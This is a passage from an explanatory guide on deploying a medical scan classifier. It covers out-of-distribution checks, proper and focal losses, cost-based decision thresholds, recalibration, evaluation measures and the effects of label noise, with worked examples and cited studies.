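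The usual remedies help only partly. Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more distinguishing features, but even the largest one tested could not tell some unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Disagreement between several trained networks can serve as a warning, but the networks agree more as training data increase, even on inputs they were never trained on. Adding a class for "anything else" works when its examples resemble the unfamiliar cases that later arrive, which a developer can seldom guarantee. Training the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of odd images improved detection of unfamiliar images on most benchmarks, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. That loss would matter to a hospital with new scanners, which needs correct readings of grainier scans more than warnings about them.

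Another approach is to model how probable each image is under the training distribution and reject improbable ones. Li and colleagues point out that the relevant quantity is how much more probable the image would be under some other distribution, and that nobody knows this other distribution in advance.

Despite these results, a detector's warnings can be right, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a scan resembles the training data. In many cases the hospital can do a simpler check using the scan's file header, which normally records the scanner, the body part, the settings and the patient's age. Software can compare these entries with the record of the training data and withhold the score when the combination is missing or rare. This rule would withhold the score for a chest scan or a scan from a new machine, but not for a scan of a rare disease taken on a familiar scanner.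 For patients with such diseases, the hospital depends on the radiologist, who reads the scan whether or not it is flagged.

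## Choosing the loss function and the decision threshold

Suppose the training data do cover a scan, and the classifier gives it a score of 0.14. The loss function partly determines whether that score means a 14% chance of an urgent finding. Whether a 14% chance is high enough to flag the scan depends on how bad a missed finding would be compared with a false alarm. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the widely used free software library scikit-learn, compares estimating the probability to forecasting the chance of rain, and acting on it to deciding whether to take an umbrella. If a developer changes the loss function to improve the probability estimates and doesn't tell the hospital, the hospital's threshold for flagging scans may no longer suit the new scores.

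### The score that minimises each loss

Take a large group of scans that look the same to the classifier, and let p be the share that are urgent. The classifier has to give them all one score, q. Squared loss gives a penalty of (1 − q)² for an urgent scan and q² for any other, so the average penalty in the group is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the score q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the average penalty is lowest only when the score equals the true probability. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper, because the slope of its average penalty is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the penalty is lowest at q = p.

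Bao and Takatsu (2025), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, state this guarantee for the full risk, which is the average loss over all possible cases. But a training set is finite, and no two scans in it are exactly alike. A large network can therefore push each training scan's score towards that scan's label, 0 or 1, and then give new scans scores that are too extreme.

Hinge loss, best known from an older kind of classifier called the support vector machine, works on the raw output z. The penalty is max(0, 1 − z) for an urgent scan and max(0, 1 + z) for any other. For a scan with probability p of being urgent, the average penalty between z = −1 and z = 1 is 1 + (1 − 2p)z. This is a straight line, so the best output is −1 whenever p is below 0.5 and +1 whenever it is above. These outputs are enough to pick the more likely class, but a scan with a 2% chance of being urgent and a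 scan with a 30% chance both get −1, so no threshold can separate them. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) notes that no formula can recover the probabilities from the ideal outputs of hinge loss. Real models don't reach this ideal and their outputs vary more, so developers can fit a curve that turns them into rough probabilities.

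Focal loss is a modified cross-entropy that computer-vision researchers introduced for tasks where one class is very rare. It multiplies each cross-entropy penalty by (1 − r)^γ, where r is the probability that the model gives to the recorded class and γ is a number the developer chooses, often 2. With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, a non-urgent scan with a score of 0.05 has r = 0.95, so its penalty is multiplied by 0.05², or 0.0025. Easy scans like this one therefore hardly affect the weights, and training concentrates on the hard ones.

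Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the best score under focal loss still identifies the more likely class, but that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. With two classes, the best score is always closer to 0.5 than the true probability is, unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives the example of 100 identical cases, 80 of them positive. A strictly proper loss leads to a score of 0.8, while focal loss with γ = 2 leads to a little under 0.63. The order of cases stays the same, because a higher true probability always gives a higher best score.

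The distortion is less regular with more than two classes. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (Shah, Cardone and Dytso, 2026) shows that focal loss generally moves probability from common classes to rarer ones, and that the best scores approach equality as γ grows. Under extreme imbalance, however, focal loss can push the smallest probabilities down further, which the paper proves cannot happen with two classes. A classifier that sorts scans into a dozen findings could therefore give a very rare finding too low a probability, even though the developer chose focal loss to help with rare findings.

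### From costs to a threshold

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of missing an urgent scan. If a scan has a probability p of being urgent, flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and clearing it costs p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving this for p gives the threshold t:

p > t, where t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a missed urgent scan, the threshold is 1/10. A scan scored 0.3 is probably not urgent, but the hospital should flag it, because the average penalty is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for clearing it and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for flagging it. For the scan scored 0.14, the difference is smaller, with an average penalty of 1.26 for clearing it and 0.86 for flagging it.

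Petrides and Verbeke (2020), in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning*, credit this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan and add two refinements. First, the cost of an error should be how much worse it is than the correct decision. If urgent patients suffer harm worth 2 even when the system flags their scans, and harm worth 9 when it does not, the cost of a miss is 7 and the threshold rises to 0.125. Second, costs can differ from case to case. Missing a bleed may be less harmful in a patient whom nurses already check every hour than in one about to go home. If the cost of a miss is 4 for the first patient and 9 for the second, their thresholds are 0.2 and 0.1.

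The rule assumes that flagging one scan does not change the consequences of flagging another. If the radiologist can review only ten flagged scans an hour, each extra flag delays the others, and the hospital needs to rank the scans instead.

### How a different loss changes the decision

Suppose the developer replaces cross-entropy with focal loss, using γ = 2, and the hospital keeps its threshold of 0.1. Consider a group of scans of which 2% are urgent. Clearing one of them costs 0.18 on average and flagging it costs 0.98, so the hospital should clear them. The average focal penalty in this group is

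0.02 × (1 − q)² × (−ln q) + 0.98 × q² × (−ln(1 − q))

which gives these values:

| Score q | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average focal penalty | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.043 |

The total penalty is lowest at a score of about 0.19, well above the threshold, so if a model minimised focal loss perfectly, the hospital would flag the whole group. At that score, focal loss multiplies the penalty for an urgent scan by 0.81² = 0.66, but the penalty for a non-urgent scan by only 0.19² = 0.036. Raising the scores of the many non-urgent scans therefore adds little to the total.

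For two classes, Komisarenko and Kull give the formula that turns a focal score back into a probability:

p / (1 − p) = (q / (1 − q))^γ × [q − γ(1 − q) ln(1 − q)] / [(1 − q) − γq ln q]

With γ = 2, a score of 0.1 corresponds to a true probability of 0.26%. If the hospital flagged everything above that score, it would be treating a miss as about 380 times as bad as a false alarm. The right threshold for these scores is 0.306, which corresponds to a true probability of 10%.

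### Class weights and resampling

Many developers deal with rare classes by giving them extra weight in the loss. If the penalty for each urgent scan counts w times, the score that minimises cross-entropy becomes

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Weighting multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by w. With w = 9, a scan with a 10% chance of being urgent gets a score of 0.5. Petrides and Verbeke describe this as a way of building the costs into the model, so that a threshold of 0.5 gives the decisions that 0.1 would give without weighting. Copying each urgent scan nine times or keeping only one in nine of the others has the same effect, but copying encourages overfitting and discarding scans loses information. With any of these methods, the developer has to retrain the model when the costs change, whereas a hospital with unweighted scores only has to move its threshold.

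The danger is that the developer builds in the costs and the hospital then applies them again. With weights of 9 and a threshold of 0.1, the hospital would flag every scan with more than a 1.2% chance of being urgent, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 81 to 1. The table shows the ideal output under each loss:

| True probability of being urgent | 2% | 10% | 30% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or squared loss (score) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
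| Focal loss, γ = 2 (score) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Cross-entropy, urgent scans weighted 9 (score) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Hinge loss (raw output z) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The 10% column gives the threshold the hospital needs with each kind of score. Hinge loss has no suitable threshold unless the developer weights the urgent scans by 9 during training, which makes the ideal output switch from −1 to +1 at 10%.

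Developers often choose weights that make the classes equally influential, without considering how harmful each kind of error is. In the training set from the two trauma centres, where 20% of scans are urgent, this means giving urgent scans a weight of 4, and the hospital's threshold would have to be 0.31. The scores also need correcting because urgent scans are rarer at the hospital. A fall from 20% urgent to 2% divides the odds by about 12, so an uncorrected score of 0.14 means only a 1.3% chance that a scan at the hospital is urgent.

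### Repairing the scores after training

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's scores without changing its weights, usually by comparing the scores with the true classes of labelled cases that were not in the training set. According to Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, ideal recalibration would remove all of the model's errors in confidence, which real techniques do not achieve.

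The simplest common method, temperature scaling, divides z by a single number T. It works well on scores from focal loss when there are two classes. For example, a score of 0.19 corresponds to z = −1.45. Dividing by T = 0.37 gives about −3.9, which the squeezing formula turns into 0.02. The same T turns 0.306 back into 0.10. Class weights need a different correction. A weight of 9 adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the z of every scan, and dividing by T cannot remove that constant. The developer can subtract 2.2 or use Platt scaling, which fits both a multiplier and a constant.

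With more than two classes, temperature scaling may not be enough for focal scores. In an artificial three-class problem with known probabilities, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that temperature scaling left a large gap between the estimated and true probabilities, while their exact formula removed nearly all the error. But the formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of the focal loss. On a standard set of small photographs, the formula made calibration worse. They attribute this to large networks overfitting the labels.

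Recalibration can correct a model's confidence without undoing any improvement focal loss has made in how it ranks cases. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studied a language model trained on its own answers. Focal loss made the model underconfident, with an average gap of 0.147 between confidence and accuracy. Recalibration cut the gap to 0.094, about the same as with standard training. The model was still better than with standard training at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.750 against 0.699.

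The hospital can also try many thresholds on its own labelled scans, without changing the scores, and keep the threshold whose errors do the least total harm. This corrects the decisions but not the scores, so a radiologist who sees "0.19" could still be misled. It also requires many urgent scans, which are scarce.

### The dispute over focal loss and calibration

Focal loss distorts probabilities, yet some researchers recommend it for calibration. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, compared it with cross-entropy on five image and text datasets. When ResNet-50, a standard network, classified photographs into 100 classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 17.5 percentage points with cross-entropy and 5.1 with focal loss. Temperature scaling reduced the gaps to 3.4 and 2.0, so focal loss kept a small advantage.

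They attribute the result to what happens late in training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce cross-entropy by enlarging its weights, which makes every score more extreme. Its wrong answers on new images then become increasingly confident. Focal loss slows the growth of the weights by shrinking the gradient for images that the network already classifies confidently.

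But Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that focal loss did worse than cross-entropy on most of 30 further datasets. On a collection of small photographs, the best γ was 0 for their smallest network, 1 for a larger one and 2 for the largest, and it rose to 3 when they trained the largest network on a tenth of the data. Komisarenko and Kull explain how both the favourable and unfavourable findings can be right. Focal loss makes a model underconfident on its training data, while overfitting makes it overconfident on new data, and the two errors can cancel out. If there is little overfitting, the model remains underconfident.

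Recent results fit this account. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) compared ten pairs of network and dataset, and focal loss had a smaller calibration error than cross-entropy in only four. Its cross-entropy models were much better calibrated than those of Mukhoti and colleagues, which left less overconfidence for focal loss to cancel. For ResNet-50 on the same 100 classes, the calibration error was 7.2 points instead of 17.5. All ten temperatures fitted for focal loss were below 1, which means that the scores needed to become more extreme. This suggests that focal loss made the models underconfident, although the paper describes it as tending towards overconfidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) also found that the effect of focal loss depends heavily on the network's architecture, and on one dataset focal loss gave worse calibration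 than no correction.

Only one of the collections that Mukhoti and colleagues used has two classes, like the hospital's problem. It contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The gap for this collection was 7.4 points with cross-entropy and 16.1 or 9.2 with two versions of focal loss. Temperature scaling reduced it to 2.6 with cross-entropy and 1.8 with both versions of focal loss. So focal loss may be worth trying for the hospital's classifier, but only if the developer recalibrates the scores before anyone applies a cost-based threshold. The developer should also check the recalibrated scores near 0.1, because when 98% of scans are not urgent, an average over all scans consists mostly of confident negatives and can hide large errors around the threshold.

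### Measures that match the decision

Developers also have to choose a measure for comparing finished models, and a poor measure can favour a useless model. At 2% prevalence, the classifier from the earlier example misses two of the 20 urgent scans in 1,000 and raises 49 false alarms, so its accuracy is 94.9%. If each miss counts as much as nine false alarms, its weighted error total is 2 × 9 + 49 = 67. A program that never flags anything has a higher accuracy, 98%, but its 20 misses give it a weighted error total of 180.

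Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that a measure should reflect the decisions people will make with the classifier. They show that accuracy correctly reflects the average harm from errors only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. They then match other measures to decisions according to whether cases compete for a limited number of places and whether the developer knows the threshold when choosing the model.

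The hospital decides about each scan separately and knows its threshold, so a suitable measure is net benefit:

net benefit = (correct flags − false flags × t / (1 − t)) / number of scans

At t = 0.1, each false flag subtracts one-ninth of the credit for a correct one. The classifier in the example therefore scores (18 − 49/9) / 1,000, or 0.0126, and the program that never flags scores 0. AUC is more suitable when the hospital can review only a limited number of scans and does not yet know how many. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it could not have shown that focal loss had turned a 2% probability into a score of 0.19.

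When the threshold is uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend strictly proper losses for evaluating classifiers. Squared loss, called the Brier score when used for evaluation, equals the average cost over all possible cost ratios, weighted equally. Cross-entropy gives more weight to extreme ratios. Medical statisticians have objected that these measures include many ratios that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues respond with versions that average only over a plausible range of thresholds.

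Their example concerns tamoxifen, a drug that some women take to prevent breast cancer. Experts disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before doctors recommend it, and have proposed thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. By the threshold formula, a threshold of 1.66% means that a missed case is 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and 3% means that it is 32 times as bad. The researchers compared four models. The one they had tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best average cross-entropy within the disputed range, 0.0123 against 0.0153. This is one dataset, but it shows that a model with worse probabilities overall can be the better choice for a particular decision.

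Few researchers evaluate classifiers this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At both the general machine-learning conference and the fairness conference, more than half of the papers on two-class problems reported accuracy, while AUC was the most common measure at the health conference. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or cross-entropy as an evaluation measure. The language model may have misread some papers, but probably not enough to change the overall picture. *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast-cancer screening, is an exception. It tests both whether focal loss and squared loss improve calibration and whether they help doctors dismiss healthy scans safely.

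The measure also affects the model itself, because developers use it to make choices on the validation set. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, objects that with three or more classes the Brier score can rate a wrong classification better than a right one. In one example, a correct forecast gets 0.653 and an incorrect one gets 0.520, where lower is better. He proposes an extra penalty for every wrong classification, but its benefit in his experiments was indistinguishable from noise. The penalty would also suit the hospital poorly, because it treats the class with the highest score as the prediction, which is right only if all errors are equally serious.

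### Who should set the costs

The developer can estimate how likely a scan is to be urgent, but has no special knowledge of how bad a missed bleed or a wasted quarter of an hour is in a particular department. The hospital should set the costs, with advice from emergency doctors, the radiologists who deal with the false alarms, and patients. It can ask each group how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Their answers will differ, and not always because somebody is mistaken. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer patients, who may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are.

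If nobody chooses a threshold, the software uses its default. In scikit-learn this is 0.5, and the documentation warns that it may not suit the task. By the threshold formula, 0.5 is right only when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. At the hospital, it would remove the flag from every scan scored between 0.1 and 0.5. Of 40 scans with calibrated scores near 0.2, about eight are urgent. Clearing all 40 would miss those eight, for a total loss of 72, while flagging all 40 would raise 32 false alarms, for a total loss of 32. This increase in loss is easy to overlook because the classifier's accuracy goes up, with eight errors on these scans instead of 32.

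A vendor's own threshold can have the same effect, particularly if the vendor chose it to maximise accuracy or does not disclose it, as with the head-CT system in Plovdiv. The hospital should therefore ask for the scores as well as the flags, and for details of the loss function and any class weights, resampling or recalibration. Without these details, it cannot tell whether a score of 0.1 means a chance of 10%, 1.2% or 0.26%.

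With calibrated scores, the hospital can work out which decisions are affected when its doctors disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose some doctors consider a miss five times as bad and others nineteen times. Their thresholds are 0.17 and 0.05, so they agree about every scan scored above 0.17 or below 0.05. The scan scored 0.14 falls between the two thresholds, so the hospital will flag it only if it adopts the second group's view.

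## Auditing labels and measurements for noise

A classifier learns to predict the labels in its training data, including the wrong ones. If its scores are well calibrated against those labels, a score of 0.14 means that 14% of similar scans are labelled "urgent". The share that really are urgent may be higher or lower. Before the hospital compares a score with a threshold based on costs, it needs to know how often the labels are wrong, for which patients, and how much error there is in the scans themselves.

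### Noise in scans and noise in labels

Input noise is error in what the scanner measures. For example, the patient may move, a metal clip may leave streaks in the image, or a low radiation dose may make it grainy. Label noise is a difference between the recorded class and the true one. A radiologist might overlook a small bleed, or a program that extracts labels from reports might misread "no evidence of haemorrhage" as a bleed.

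Measurement noise affects scores differently from label noise. Suppose 20% of patients are urgent, and a bright patch is present in 90% of urgent patients and 5% of the others. If the scanner shows every patch correctly, 82% of patients with a patch are urgent, compared with 2.6% of those without one. Now suppose grain in the scans makes 10% of readings wrong, whether or not a patch is present. Then 59% of patients who appear to have a patch are urgent, compared with 5% of the rest. A classifier trained on the grainy scans would learn these probabilities, which are correct for grainy scans. Steady measurement noise therefore makes patients harder to tell apart but leaves the scores calibrated. If the noise changes after training, the scores become wrong. For example, a classifier trained on sharp scans would still report 82% for a grainy scan that appears to show a patch, when the correct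 figure is 59%.

Label noise, by contrast, makes the scores wrong even if the noise never changes, because the classifier predicts the recorded class rather than the true class the hospital wants.

The hospital can measure input noise without exposing patients to more radiation. Its physicists can scan a phantom, an object of known density, and compare the image with the known values. Staff can also add simulated grain to stored scans, or reconstruct the same raw measurements with different settings, and run each version through the classifier. If a scan scores 0.12 in one version and 0.08 in another, whether it is flagged depends on noise.

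### How wrong labels shift the scores

Researchers classify label noise by what it depends on. With uniform noise, every label is equally likely to be wrong, as when a clerk makes random typing errors. With class-dependent noise, the error rate depends on the true class, as when busy readers overlook bleeds more often than they report bleeds that aren't there. With case-dependent noise, the error rate depends on the scan, as when readers miss small bleeds more often than large ones.

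For uniform and class-dependent noise, a short formula gives the effect on the scores. Let r1 be the share of urgent scans that readers label "not urgent", and r0 the share of other scans that they label "urgent". In a group of scans with a true probability p of being urgent, correct labels contribute (1 − r1)p to the share labelled urgent, and wrong labels contribute r0(1 − p). Adding the two gives

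noisy probability = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1)p

Gish, Silovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks*, point out that this is a straight line, which rises with p as long as r0 + r1 is below 1. The order of the cases therefore stays the same, and putting the intended threshold into the formula as p gives the threshold to use with the noisy scores. The table shows the result for two kinds of noise:

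| | 40% of urgent scans labelled "not urgent" | 20% of all labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that a 0.5 threshold demands | 83% | 50% |
| Threshold that restores 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| True probability that a 0.1 threshold demands | 17% | None: every scan gets a flag |
| Threshold that restores 10% | 0.06 | 0.26 |

In the first column the noisy probability is 0.6p, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If the hospital kept its threshold of 0.1, it would treat a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm, instead of nine times. In the second column the noisy probability is 0.2 + 0.6p. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.2, so the hospital's threshold would flag everyone. A developer who tested only the default threshold of 0.5 would not notice the problem, because the noisy probability is 0.5 when p is 0.5.

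Gish and colleagues note that even if 49% of labels in each class were wrong, a perfect model of the noisy labels would still support the right decisions. Real models are imperfect, and correcting their probabilities for label noise multiplies any error by 1/(1 − r0 − r1), which is 1.67 with 20% uniform noise. Noisy labels also vary more from sample to sample. At that noise level, for a group of scans with a true probability of 10%, the developer would need about six times as many labelled scans to estimate that probability as precisely as with clean labels.

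For neural networks, Gish and colleagues treat the noise as a change in class frequencies and correct for it by adding a constant to z. This can fail at low thresholds. If 20% of the scans in a training set are urgent and the labels have 20% uniform noise, their correction moves the threshold from 0.1 to 0.17. The lowest possible score is 0.2, so the classifier would still flag every scan. The straight-line formula is safer. The hospital should first use it to recover the true probability, then adjust for the lower share of urgent scans among its own patients.

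A classifier can learn a good ranking from very poor labels if the noise is class-dependent, because such noise preserves the order of cases. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (Pfahler, Bunse and Morik, 2021) describes classifiers trained to pick out gamma rays in recordings from a telescope that other particles, called hadrons, also trigger. Nobody can label the real recordings by hand, so astronomers normally train classifiers on costly simulations. Pfahler and colleagues instead used the direction of arrival, labelling everything from the patch of sky around a known gamma-ray source as a gamma ray and everything from background patches as a hadron. Many of these labels are wrong, but the resulting classifiers matched those trained on simulations.

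Setting the threshold still requires outside information. The telescope team set it by maximising a statistical test for the presence of the source, and needed only one of the two noise rates, which can be calculated from the sizes of the patches. A hospital has no such test, so it has to estimate both rates or set the threshold using a small set of scans with reliable labels.

### Which wrong labels do the most damage

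Real errors are rarely spread evenly within a class. When r0 and r1 vary from one kind of scan to another, no single threshold can correct for the errors in every kind.

Noise near the decision threshold does the most harm in the sense that a few wrong labels there change many decisions. If a group of scans has a 12% chance of being urgent and readers miss a fifth of its urgent cases, the classifier learns a score of 0.096, which is below the threshold of 0.1, and stops flagging the whole group. In a group with a 90% chance, readers would have to miss nearly nine in ten urgent cases before the score fell below 0.1.

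Each of these decisions does little harm, however. At a 12% chance, clearing a scan has an expected loss of 1.08 and flagging it 0.88, so the wrong choice adds only 0.2. At a 90% chance, the wrong choice adds 8. Label errors do the most harm when readers consistently mislabel clear-cut cases. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with artificial data in up to ten overlapping classes. The most harmful noise pattern tested put the wrong labels on the cases farthest from the true boundary. It significantly lowered a neural network's accuracy when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong, because wrong labels concentrated in one region create a false boundary there. (The abstract describes noise that "targets decision boundaries", which is easy to misread as noise close to the true boundary.) Uniform noise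 did little damage until it reached a tipping point of 90% of labels with ten classes and 50% with two.

The evidence from real photographs is weaker. When 20% of the labels in a ten-class collection were wrong, the performance of each of four training methods differed by less than two percentage points between case-dependent and class-dependent noise. However, the case-dependent noise in that test followed visual similarity between images and did not specifically target clear cases.

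A hospital could produce the harmful pattern without noticing. Suppose the trauma centres labelled a scan "urgent" if the patient had surgery within a day. Very old patients with large bleeds are often too frail for surgery, so the centres would label many of their scans "not urgent". The classifier would then learn to classify some of the most obvious bleeds in the training set as not urgent.

### How large networks memorise wrong labels

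The noise formula assumes that a network gives similar scans the same score, equal to the share of those scans labelled urgent. But a large network can fit each label separately, including wrong ones, as Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) note in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*.

The gradient, which for cross-entropy is the score minus the label, shows how this happens. Once a network has learned what bleeding looks like, a correctly labelled urgent scan with a score of 0.95 has a gradient of −0.05. A similar scan mislabelled "not urgent" has a gradient of +0.95, so it pulls on the weights 19 times as hard. If the network has enough weights, it can fit the wrong label by using a detail peculiar to that scan, such as the position of a breathing tube, while hardly changing the scores of other training scans. A new patient's scan with the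 same detail may then score too low.

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained a standard network with cross-entropy on images of bowel tissue in nine classes, with uniform label noise at a rate of 50%. The network learned the real pattern first, and its accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 93.8%. It then learned the wrong labels, and its accuracy fell to 52.3% by the end of training.

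The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Ma and colleagues chose the stopping point using held-back images with equally noisy labels and got 93.0% accuracy, so even poor labels can be used to decide when to stop. Early stopping helps less if the errors resemble a real pattern. In another test at the same noise rate, the wrong labels followed the confusions of a trained network, much as a human reader confuses tissues that look alike, and accuracy peaked at only 76.6%.

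Umar and colleagues studied networks of many sizes trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. In large networks, moderate label noise hardly affected the information in the hidden layers, and most of the damage was close to the output. If the same is true of networks that classify scans, a developer may be able to repair a classifier damaged by label noise by retraining only its last layer on a modest number of clean labels.

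### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong test labels distort the measured error rate. If 5% of test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier agrees with only 95% of them and scores 95%. More generally, if a two-class classifier has true accuracy a, and a share e of the labels is wrong independently of the classifier's own errors, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.05, the measured accuracy is 90.5%. But the errors are often not independent. A classifier that has learned the labellers' habits and repeats all their mistakes would score 100%, although it is right only 95% of the time.

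The distortion is much larger for rare classes. If 20 of 1,000 test scans are urgent and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, one urgent scan is labelled "not urgent" and 49 of the other 980 are labelled "urgent". That makes 68 scans labelled "urgent". A perfect classifier flags only 19 of them, so its measured sensitivity is 28%, and a hospital that trusted these labels would reject it.

Even the best-known test sets contain many wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten of them, covering images, text and sound. A program flagged labels that a trained model's predictions suggested were wrong. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they checked only a sample. The error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten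 digits to about 10% for quick sketches. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used to compare image classifiers, the search found errors in 6% of the validation set. When experts also examined images that the program had not flagged, the estimate rose to about 20%.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) provides new labels for all 50,000 images in that set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those for the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The paper also reports that 33.3% of images have several valid labels, as when a photo shows a desk with a computer mouse, a keyboard and a telephone on it.

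The 2021 estimate of 20% and the new figure of 12% are closer than they look, because the experts in 2021 also counted an image as an error if the original label was valid but another label was equally valid. Excluding those images would lower their estimate to roughly 9%. The figure of 33.3% depends even more on definitions, since earlier re-labelling projects put the share between 11% and 22%. Volkov and colleagues had at first asked their annotators to label every visible object, but found that the results depended on how hard each person looked.

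The new labels raised the scores of general-purpose models much more than those of classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and two other general-purpose models also gained 5 to 6 points. The ImageNet-trained classifiers gained at most 1.2 points, and the best of them, EVA-02, went from 91.33% to 91.38%. Some of these gains come from more lenient marking, because an answer now counts as right if it matches any valid label. But this applies to every model, so it does not easily explain the difference. A likely reason is that the ImageNet-trained classifiers had already learned the dataset's labelling habits. Among images with one valid label and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 was right on 46% and EVA-02 on 36%, although EVA-02 was far ahead overall.

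Northcutt and colleagues found a more extreme case in 2021 when they ranked 34 models on only the mislabelled ImageNet images. The large model NASNet came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The reversal is partly arithmetic, because a model that matches a wrong label can't also match the right one. Rankings on the whole test set barely changed, but they would change if errors were more common, as they may well be in a hospital's own data. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

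### Training methods that tolerate noise

A developer who knows that some labels are wrong can change the training method instead of the labels. One approach corrects the loss. Suppose readers mislabel 40% of urgent scans and no others. Let L1 be the usual penalty for a truly urgent scan at a given score, and L0 the penalty for any other scan. The developer keeps L0 for scans labelled "not urgent", and for scans labelled "urgent" uses

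(L1 − 0.4 × L0) / 0.6

A truly urgent scan has a 60% chance of the second penalty and a 40% chance of the first, so its average penalty is exactly L1. The corrected loss is therefore right on average, provided the developer knows the noise rates.

Other methods change the loss to penalise the network less for confidently predicting a class other than the labelled one, or they drop the training examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that their labels are wrong. The most elaborate methods also replace suspect labels with the network's own predictions.

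Ma and colleagues tested ten such methods on seven medical image collections. Many worked well on artificial noise. One of these, Co-teaching, trains two networks that choose low-loss examples for each other. With 50% uniform noise on the bowel-tissue images, it was still 82.8% accurate at the end of training, compared with 52.3% for ordinary training.

The results on real errors were much worse. One collection contains retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease by community health workers and later by experts. The researchers trained on the health workers' grades and tested on the experts' grades. When they also used the health workers' grades to choose the stopping point, as a developer without expert grades would have to, ordinary training reached 59.4%. The best of the ten methods reached 55.1%, and Co-teaching reached 36.9%. By the end of training, ordinary training had fallen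 to 46.4%. The paper's table shows four methods above that figure, although its text mentions only one. On the other two collections with real errors, two methods that modify training without discarding examples were slightly better than ordinary training.

The methods that discard high-loss examples fail because examples from rare classes have a high loss even when their labels are correct, since the network has seen few of them. On a set of skin images with 20% artificial noise, Co-teaching threw out every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. A method like this could discard the hospital's urgent scans and still have good overall accuracy. The benchmark leaves out methods designed specifically for medical images, because their code was not public, and some of those may do better.

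### Why nobody can say which patients are affected

Even when a noise-tolerant method works as intended, its guarantee applies only to averages. Suppose the training set has 2,000 urgent scans and 8,000 others, and readers labelled 5% of the urgent ones "not urgent". The developer knows that about 100 of the 8,100 "not urgent" labels are wrong, but if the noise depends only on the class, nothing in the record shows which ones.

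Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, call this a "lottery of mistakes". They say that a case suffers regret when its prediction appears to be a mistake given the recorded label but is correct given the true class, or the reverse. They prove that the expected regret for a case equals the probability that its label is wrong, given what the developer knows.

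Correcting the loss does not remove regret, because training with the corrected loss amounts to accepting, for each case, the most likely guess about whether its label is wrong. In the example, each "not urgent" label has only a 1.2% chance of being wrong, so the best guess for every scan is that its label is right. Yet the chance that all 8,100 labels are right is practically zero. The probability that every guess is correct shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

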